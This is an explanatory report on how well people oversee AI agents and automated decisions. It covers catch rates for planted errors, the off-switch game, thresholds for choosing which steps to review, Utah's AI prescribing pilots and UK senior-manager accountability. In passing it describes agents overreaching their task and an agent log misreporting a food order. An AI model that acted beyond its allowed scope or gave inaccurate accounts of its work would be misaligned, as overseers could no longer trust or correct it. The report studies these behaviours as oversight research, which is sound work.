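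Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Following the AI would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did. The experiment did not mark individual recommendations as wrong, so it gives no catch rate. Participants overrode the AIs often, but they did not reject the generic AI's advice more often than the fair AI's, as people who were good at spotting discrimination should have. The two AIs probably agreed about many pairs, so the comparison could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

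In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their job as representing their employer, and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override. An insurer that asks its officers to "watch for unfairness" without saying what counts as unfair can probably expect a similar response.

Automation bias is well documented elsewhere. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. An employer therefore cannot assume whether reviewers in a particular job will reject too much good advice or accept too much bad advice.

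### Experienced users of Claude Code

Experiments last minutes or hours, and people may supervise differently after months with the same agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records of ordinary use. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

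One interpretation is that these users have become less vigilant. Instead of approving each action before it runs, they rely on interrupting the agent, which only helps if they notice a bad action while it is happening. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) found that people who watched an agent use a website often missed quick, subtle actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what it had done. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

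Anthropic prefers a different reading, in which experienced users supervise more selectively. A new user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse before anything happens. An experienced user lets routine work run and steps in when something goes wrong. The company's later figures give this some support, since users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

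The usage data do not show which of the two readings is right, because an interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Users caught a bad step in only some of these cases. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it, and some may have wanted automatic approval from the start, since the default then was to ask about every action.

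The dangerous-command test is better evidence of how much protection prompts give. If people refuse only 13.6% of such commands when a prompt shows them the text, experienced users who turn prompts off may not be giving up much protection. We still don't know whether those users catch more errors by interrupting than they did with prompts. A study could test this by planting the same errors in the work of users with and without prompts.

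### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

Two older field studies looked at officials making real decisions, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a risk tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. For the highest scores, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated. The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low.

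De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no warning about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could check the family's records, which gave them evidence independent of the score. Most of the errors were small, so they were not especially easy to catch.

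Bail judges also have evidence of their own, such as what they observe in court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The data cover one US city from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

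The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to a striking event. This fits with how the call workers drew on the phone call.

The studies conflict less than they seem to because the researchers measured different things. In the hotline study, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues asked whether the overrides led to better decisions than the algorithm would have made. A group of officials could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if they overrode wrong scores somewhat more often than right ones but still overrode many right ones.

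The tasks also differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used predictions of what people will do. A bail decision is a prediction, and nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Claims work includes both. Checking whether the agent counted an invoice twice is diagnosis, which the officer can settle from the file. Overriding a fraud score on a hunch about the customer is closer to what the judges did, and an insurer has good reason to be wary of such overrides.

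### Green's argument against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Drawing on evidence of this kind, Green argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend by promising that a person will catch the errors, which gives the public a false sense of security.

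Suppose the insurer's staff used to get five claims in every thousand wrong, and the agent gets ten wrong. The board adopts the agent only because a manager promises that officers will review every payment. If the officers catch 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, between eight and nine remain. That is slightly better than the agent would do unsupervised, but customers now suffer more errors than before. Cigna's doctors signed refusals after an average of 1.2 seconds, so a reviewer's signature may not mean that anyone examined the case closely.

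Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often introduce AI because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then appoint those same experts to correct it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before using it. The public could then review that justification. The agency could still keep a human reviewer, as long as somebody has measured what the reviewer catches.

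Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too broad. The call workers did it to some extent, as did one judge in ten, and people in Yan's simulation stopped more than half of the overreach. Green's objection to requiring a reviewer without ever checking the results is better supported, because the catch rates above range from 13.6% to 59.6% and no one could have predicted them from a job description.

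### Workload, training, feedback and test errors

Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers fail because of how organisations treat them, and that they would catch more mistakes with a lighter workload, proper training, feedback on their decisions and regular tests with planted errors. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

**Workload.** Anthropic reports that its testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This agrees with the 290 reports of file damage, in which users who faced hundreds of prompts stopped reading them. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. Even the early rate was low, so fewer prompts would not have made this kind of review reliable. In Yan's simulation, the catch rate was no better with ten prompts than with 18, though neither number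 is large enough to tire anyone.

**Skill and training.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An insurer would probably do better with an officer who knows claims than with one who knows the software.

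The results for training in oversight are weaker than those for skill at the underlying task. Sterz and colleagues report that the benefits of training overseers, and of showing them confidence scores, seem inconsistent. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had been told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds.

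Better displays have not solved the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a food order, when the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

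Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. This is the most encouraging figure for the defenders, but everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Feedback did not make people better at judging their own work. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

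Seeing the agent fail also made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second number comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

**Planted test errors.** The insurer could put known errors into the officer's queue, set the payment service to block them whatever the officer decides, and tell the officer afterwards which ones they missed. None of these experiments tested whether this raises the catch rate, but there are indirect reasons to think it might. It would supply the feedback that seemed to help the programmers, and it would make errors less rare. The effect of a visible failure faded quickly, which suggests that an occasional test would do little and the insurer would need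 to plant errors often.

Planted errors already work as a way to measure reviewers. Anthropic and Dissanayake and colleagues both obtained their catch rates that way. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum see a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. The resources needed look manageable for a single insurer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising items beside the errors to measure false stops, so the test set should also include correct payments that look odd, such as a very high but genuine repair bill.

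Tests with few planted errors give only a rough estimate of an officer's catch rate. If an officer catches all four planted errors, the measured rate is 100%, which is hard to believe and makes the calculated sensitivity infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. If an officer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%. To find out whether officers improved after a change in workload or training, an insurer would need to plant hundreds of errors.

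## Which steps are worth a person's review

A reviewer who catches some bad steps will also stop some good ones and take time over all of them. Review prevents more harm than it causes on some steps but makes the results worse on others. A simple model from game theory helps to identify which steps benefit from review.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that can take one action on a person's behalf. The action has a value to the person, *U*, which may be positive or negative. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only a range of possible values with a probability for each. It moves first and has three options:

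- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

The game ends after one action, so it describes a single step well despite its name. If the claims agent proposes a payment and the officer halts it, the result for that payment is 0 and nothing else changes.

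A machine that doesn't wait for a person's review must make the same choice in all the cases it can't tell apart. If *U* is the value of acting in a given case, acting is worth the average, E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0, so the best the machine can do is max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits for a person who judges perfectly and whose review uses no time or other resources, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. Each case then yields max(*U*, 0), so waiting is worth the average, E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least as large as max(E[*U*], 0), because max(*U*, 0) is never lower than *U* or 0.

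Suppose a step gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1:

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Perfect review therefore adds 5, which is exactly the expected loss that the person prevents.

The machine benefits from waiting only because the person's answer depends on the value of the action. If lightning sometimes cut the connection, it would stop good and bad payments in the same proportion, and the machine would gain nothing by exposing itself to that risk. The off-switch game also differs from the indifference method for corrigible systems, because the machine does better by allowing a stop, while indifference at best leaves it with no reason to resist one.

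The advantage disappears if the machine is certain of *U* and the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For intermediate cases, they assume that the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

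*Δ* = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the value that would be lost if the overrulings were random.

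A designer could strengthen a machine's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a machine that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes inefficient. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine needs some uncertainty to leave the off switch working for a person who makes mistakes.

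### What an imperfect reviewer adds

Now suppose the reviewer catches a share *h* of the bad steps, wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones, and costs *c* per step. In the example above, catching bad steps saves 0.1 × 50 × *h*, or 5*h*. Stopping good steps loses 0.9 × 10 × *f*, or 9*f*. Review improves matters only if

5*h* − 9*f* > *c*

A reviewer who catches 60% of bad steps and wrongly stops 10% of good ones adds 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 before the cost of their time. The table shows what happens to the same reviewer as the system or the stakes change:

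| Bad steps | Loss from each | Value unreviewed | With perfect review | With this reviewer | Reviewer's gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.10 | +2.10 |
| 5% | 50 | 7.00 | 9.50 | 7.55 | +0.55 |
| 1% | 50 | 9.40 | 9.90 | 8.71 | −0.69 |
| 1% | 500 | 4.90 | 9.90 | 6.91 | +2.01 |

When the share of bad steps falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer goes from useful to harmful despite being no less accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more good steps to stop by mistake. The share of stops that are mistaken rises from 60% to 94%. Even without counting the reviewer's time, review does more harm than good when fewer than about 3.2% of steps are bad.

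The reviewer could respond by demanding more evidence before stopping anything. In signal detection terms, this would raise their criterion without changing their sensitivity. When 1% of steps are bad, the best criterion stops about 12% of the bad steps and 0.3% of the good ones. That turns the loss into a gain of only about 0.03 per step, which would hardly justify a glance at the screen. So a company that halves its agent's error rate every few months should expect to reconsider the reviewer's job, even where review used to work well.

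A larger loss per bad step makes the reviewer more valuable. The table's last row has the same error rate as the third, but each error loses ten times as much, and the reviewer is almost as valuable as in the first row. When 1% of steps are bad, this reviewer is worth having if a bad step loses more than 165, not counting the cost of their time.

The loss from a false stop matters just as much. In the game, a stopped action never happens, so stopping a good step loses its whole value of 10. But a claims officer who holds a correct payment for a day, checks it and releases it may lose only 1. If 1% of steps are bad and each bad step loses 50, the reviewer then gains about 0.2 instead of losing 0.69. An insurer can therefore justify reviewing many more steps if its officers hold doubtful payments rather than refuse them.

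Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a fallible person, whose chance of making a wrong decision falls steeply as the loss from it grows. Real reviewers probably don't improve so reliably as the stakes rise. A duplicate invoice is no easier for the officer to notice when the amount is large, and Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Separate catch and false-stop rates, measured for the kind of step in question, are a safer basis for deciding which steps to review.

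### When the machine has information the person lacks

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. Both still want the same outcome, and the person still reasons perfectly from what they know.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has obtained code that works on one of the two versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

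| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing would yield −1 on average, while a person with version 2.0 should agree, because agreeing would yield +2 on average. The average payoff over all four combinations is then 1.

The person and the machine can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks for approval only when the code is modern. The person again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four results are now +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. Running legacy code without asking risks little because it can do only slight damage. The person can also infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Always deferring to the person is therefore no longer optimal, even though the person is rational and shares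 the machine's goal.

Giving the person more information works as a remedy if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. In the example, the person would then run the code only in the two favourable cases, for an average result of 2, and the machine could always wait. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make it better for the machine to wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the best arrangement is for the machine to run one type of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person gets to decide less often. Garber and colleagues also show that a machine that can send one extra message may go from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

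Extra information never makes the result worse if both sides respond in the best way, but it can if the person ignores what a request for approval implies. Suppose only 1% of all payments are wrong, but 10% of those the software sends to the claims officer are. An officer who treats these payments as ordinary ones will be far too trusting. The insurer should tell the officer why the software selected a payment and how often such payments are wrong.

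The result is a weak argument for letting an agent decide for itself when to ask. Garber and colleagues assume a shared goal, a single round and free human feedback, and they note that the values in such a model may omit some of what people want. An insurer cannot check that these conditions hold for its agent. It can, however, have the agent show the invoices behind each figure and use a separate program, with rules written by people, to choose which payments to review.

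### Choosing the steps

In January 2026, Singapore's government published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which gives guidance to organisations that use AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the first framework specifically for such agents. It recommends technical and non-technical measures, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define "significant checkpoints" that require a person's approval, as summarised in FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* (2026). The agency behind the framework also warns that people may trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past, Fintech News Singapore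 reports.

The model helps to decide which checkpoints are significant. If *p* is the share of bad steps, *L* the loss from a bad one and *D* the cost of stopping a good one, review is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D* + *c*

*L* is the loss that remains after the organisation has tried to put things right, so it reflects both the size of the loss and how far it can be reversed. If the agent overpays by £210 and two customers in three return the money when asked, the average loss is £70 plus the cost of asking. If a wrong letter leads a customer to scrap a repairable car, hardly anything can be recovered, so the letter may deserve review more than a larger payment. Huang and Zhou likewise sort an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. They warn that very coarse classes block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

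*p* is uncertain when a case is unlike earlier ones. An insurer may know that its agent gets 1% of ordinary car claims wrong, but that rate is little help in estimating *p* for its first claim for a flooded electric car. By reviewing that claim, the officer also learns whether the agent can handle the next one. The agent's confidence is a weak guide to novelty, as the double-counted invoice showed when the agent gave it a score of 97%. The software could instead check for obvious differences from past claims, such as a repairer, a type of damage or an amount that it has no record of.

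The more often a step occurs, the weaker the case for having a person review it each time, because the reviews take more time in total and people catch less after many prompts. Frequent steps also allow other methods. If the agent makes a payment a thousand times a day, there is enough data to estimate the error rate and correct the cause. There is almost no data on a step that happens twice a year, such as a change to the standard refusal letter, but an officer can easily spend an hour reviewing it.

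If the agent's errors are independent, catching one doesn't help find the rest, so somebody has to find each separately. If they share a cause, such as a wrong deduction in the rules, finding one can lead the insurer to correct every affected claim, so it doesn't need a person at each step. The reviewer's errors should be independent of the agent's and of any second reviewer's. An officer who checks the agent's sums against the same faulty price guide will approve its errors. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors catch 84% between them if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they miss the same ones.

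### Every step, a sample or a threshold

These rules can turn harmful review into useful review by concentrating it where the errors are. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a day, of which ten are wrong. Each correct payment is worth 10, each wrong one loses 50, and a false stop loses the full 10. The officer catches 60% of wrong payments, stops 10% of correct ones and needs two minutes for each. A rule based on amount and novelty picks out 50 payments that contain five of the ten errors. The insurer could review every payment, a random tenth of them, or only those 50:

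| | Time | Errors caught | Correct payments stopped | Effect on the day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 33 hours 20 minutes | 6 | 99 | −690 |
| Random sample of 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.6 | 9.9 | −69 |
| The 50 selected payments | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 | 4.5 | +105 |

The threshold does best because one in ten of the payments it selects is wrong. Reviewing only those payments catches half as many errors as reviewing every payment, in a twentieth of the time. The comparison probably overstates how many errors a full review would catch, since a reviewer is unlikely to maintain a 60% catch rate through 33 hours of reading.

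Random sampling is a poor way to prevent errors, but it is the only one of these methods that shows, with little reviewing, how many errors the threshold misses. To measure this, the officer can read payments after they have gone out, which avoids false stops. A daily sample of 100 contains one wrong payment on average. After a month the officer would have seen about 20, enough to notice if the agent has begun to settle claims just below the review limit, or if a type of claim nobody thought risky is producing errors. The insurer still needs the threshold to prevent losses, but it also needs the sample to keep the threshold up to date.

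Huang and Zhou add another option, which they call blast radius control. Limits built into the software, such as spending caps and restricted access to networks and files, contain the damage an agent can do even when nobody is watching. For the claims agent, a cap of £20,000 an hour on all payments would stop a runaway fault that nobody could detect from a single payment. It would not prevent wrong refusals, because they cost the insurer no money.

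### Utah's AI prescriptions

The US state of Utah is testing how far people can withdraw from individual steps in medicine. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne, after a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Can a physician stop a prescription before it reaches the patient? |
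|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription | Yes |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | No |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | No |

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. The pilot therefore follows the order implied by the model, measuring the error rate before ending prior approval. Review in stage 2 still reveals nearly everything it would in stage 1, but a patient may use the wrong treatment for a week before a physician reads the file. Nolla describes acne treatment as well understood and low risk. If that is right, a week's delay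 does little lasting harm, and the burden of approving every prescription in advance would soon outweigh the benefit.

The targets test for common errors much better than for rare ones. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 such patients, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because a physician who first reads a proposed prescription may accept one that they would not have written. In stage 3, a physician has a one-in-ten chance of seeing a bad prescription that causes no noticeable side effect, such as one for a patient who never had acne.

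The state has kept control over the system as a whole. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months from the launch, and every party must sign any change to the safety protocol. The company is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

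An earlier Utah pilot, run with the company Doctronic, applies almost the same stages to a wider range of drugs. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medications, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards. After that they review 5–10% a month, Healthesystems reports. A mistaken renewal of a psychiatric drug could do far more harm than the wrong acne cream, yet the final sample is no bigger. But a clinician has already chosen the drug, which should make errors rarer, so the sample size alone doesn't settle which pilot is more cautious.

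Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, notes that the Doctronic pilot has meaningful safeguards, including these reviews, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. The state's medical board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in April 2026, in *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, that a physician was still reviewing every refill, but this is true only of the first phase. Meanwhile, the state has approved three more pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

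### Moving people from steps to the system

The argument for taking people off individual steps altogether starts with the falling error rate. As an agent improves, a reviewer with fixed abilities first adds less and then does harm. Meanwhile, automated checks are getting better at the same task. In Anthropic's test, people reviewing after such a check would have added almost nothing. The faults that remain are often small and systematic, like the 3% underpayment, which an analyst can find in a day's figures but no officer can see in a single file. The same analyst would need most of a week to read 1,000 files and catch about six isolated errors. On this view, an insurer wastes its officers by keeping them at the approval screen when it needs them to write tests, study samples and set limits.

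This argument is right for ordinary, frequent and correctable steps. It fails for steps that are rare and potentially catastrophic, because system-level oversight uses past errors to prevent later ones. If a single error could bankrupt the insurer or kill a patient, that may be too late. Suppose a step goes wrong once in 100,000 times but then loses 500,000. Its expected loss is 5, the same as in the original example with 10% bad steps, and a reviewer who catches 60% of bad steps and stops 10% of good ones is worth about 2 per step. A sample of a few hundred cases would almost certainly miss the danger.

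The weak point of this reply is that nobody knows such probabilities. If the true figure is one in ten million, the expected loss is only 0.05, and the same reviewer loses almost 1 per step through false stops. People can also imagine a catastrophe at almost any step, so a list of checkpoints meant to cover every disaster would soon include almost every step. An organisation can limit the problem by making stops less harmful. If stopping a good step loses 0.1 instead of 10, because the step can safely wait an hour, the reviewer gains about 3 per step at the higher probability and about 0.02 at the lower one, not counting the reviewer's time.

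Software limits do not remove the need for a person either. If the insurer caps every payment at £50,000, somebody will eventually have to lift the cap for a customer whose house has burned down and who is owed £300,000, which makes the cap an approval gate. A person would also have to approve the step if the agent proposed sending 40,000 customers a letter cancelling their cover. A claims agent might produce only a handful of such steps in a month, so an officer could spend an hour on each, call the customer, and ask a colleague to check the file separately. None of this is possible with 240 payments a day.

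## How senior-manager accountability rules apply to AI-run processes

Somebody at the insurer decides how many claims officers to employ, which of the agent's steps they review and how long they get for each. In UK financial services, such decisions fall under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named senior managers personally accountable for parts of their firms. A financial regulator approves these managers for defined senior roles. The regime originated with a 2013 parliamentary commission, which found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for failures by saying that they had not known or that a committee had decided. It has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

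### How the UK regime works

An insurer that wants to appoint a chief operations officer must first be satisfied that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies for approval to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA needs the FCA's consent to approve the appointment. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. The insurer must keep this statement up to date and assign each part of its business to a senior manager.

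Below the senior managers, the regime has two further groups:

| | Senior manager | Certified employee | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the person | The firm, then the regulator, before the person starts | The firm, at least once a year | The employer, as for any job |
| Conduct rules | The general rules and four extra ones | The general rules | The general rules, except for staff such as cleaners and receptionists |
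| Answers for | Their own conduct and their area of the business | Their own conduct | Their own conduct |
| At the insurer | Chief operations officer | Perhaps the head of motor claims | Claims officer |

The general conduct rules require people to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, to be open with the regulators, and to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their area is under effective control and complies with the rules. They must delegate only to suitable people, oversee their work, and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

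Certification covers people who are not senior managers but could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. A firm must certify anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm, but there is no matching category for someone who approves an AI claims agent. That person needs a certificate only if their job falls into another category, such as managing a significant business unit.

The reforms of April 2026 left this structure in place. Three months later, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, described the same approval, statement of responsibilities and duty to take reasonable steps.

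### What the regulator has to prove

A senior manager does not break the law merely because something went wrong in their area. Under the duty of responsibility, in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA has to prove four things:

- the person was a senior manager at the time;
- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
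- the person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or to end it.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, who would have had to show that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that version in 2016. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA must also judge a manager without hindsight, by what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that role and with the information then available. If the FCA proves its case, it can fine the manager, censure them publicly or restrict what they may do, and the manager can take the matter to a tribunal.

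The closest precedent for an AI system involves ordinary software. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. In particular, it found that the bank had not obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The PRA relied on a conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility, but both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. A senior manager who deploys a claims agent because its supplier says it is ready would be taking a similar risk.

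### A wrongly refused claim

Suppose a pipe bursts and a customer claims £4,000. The AI agent misreads the plumber's report, decides that the pipe had been leaking for months and prepares a refusal, because the policy excludes gradual damage. The claims officer approves the refusal. The customer complains, and seven weeks later the insurer pays.

The FCA's insurance rules require an insurer to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, so the refusal may well have breached them. The rules bind the insurer even though software proposed the refusal. The FCA would be very unlikely to open a case against a manager over one refusal, which the customer can take to the Financial Ombudsman Service. It might do so if the agent had misread plumbers' reports in the same way for a year.

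The regime doesn't define a "head of claims" role, so who is accountable depends on how the insurer has divided the work. It may have given claims to the chief operations officer, whose role covers internal operations and technology, or to a claims director who holds the catch-all role of "other overall responsibility". If one person answers for claims and another for technology, each could blame the other's area for a wrong refusal. The insurer can prevent this by recording in one of the two statements who answers for the agent's decisions on claims. In this example, the chief operations officer answers for both.

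The claims officer does not hold a regulator's approval and probably does not hold a certificate. The general conduct rules still apply, and an officer who approved refusals without opening them could breach the rule on skill, care and diligence. But the officer is not accountable for the agent, the number of cases in the queue or colleagues' errors.

Whether the chief operations officer took reasonable steps depends largely on what the insurer wrote down before anyone complained. Suppose the agent proposes 80 refusals a day, and an officer needs six minutes to check one properly. That makes eight hours, a full day's work for one person without breaks. The insurer's files could contain either of these sets of records:

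| Question | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent do? | The supplier's product description | A list of its steps, which of them need approval, and why |
| Can the reviewers do their job? | "A person approves every refusal" | 80 refusals a day, six minutes each, two officers, and a catch rate measured with planted errors |
| Would the manager hear of a problem? | A monthly total of closed claims | Overrides, successful complaints and the results of a random sample, by type of claim |
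| What did the manager do? | "The committee noted the report" | 3 March: 6 of 40 sampled leak refusals were wrong. 4 March: the agent stopped refusing leak claims, and staff began to reopen old ones |

The weak set might describe a careful insurer, but it gives no way to confirm that. Its sentence about a person approving every refusal was equally true at Cigna. The strong set would help the chief operations officer even though the insurer was wrong to refuse the customer, because the law requires reasonable steps, not error-free decisions.

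Good records can also count against a manager. If tests show that officers catch four wrong refusals in ten, and the manager reads this and changes nothing, the FCA can use the results as evidence. Not testing is unlikely to be safer, because managers are judged by what someone in their position could reasonably be expected to do, and planting a few dozen errors in a queue is an inexpensive, ordinary check. A manager who knows that officers miss six wrong refusals in ten can still defend the process by showing what else they did about it, such as adding a second check on large claims and a quick route for complaints.

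### Connecting the manager with the person at the screen

The chief operations officer, who was the senior manager, could not have stopped the refusal of the £4,000 claim because they would never have seen the file. The officer who had it on screen for a few minutes could have stopped the refusal, but could not have changed the agent's instructions or hired a colleague. The SM&CR normally separates the power to stop a step from accountability for it, whereas under medicines law the Qualified Person who can withhold a batch also answers for its certification.

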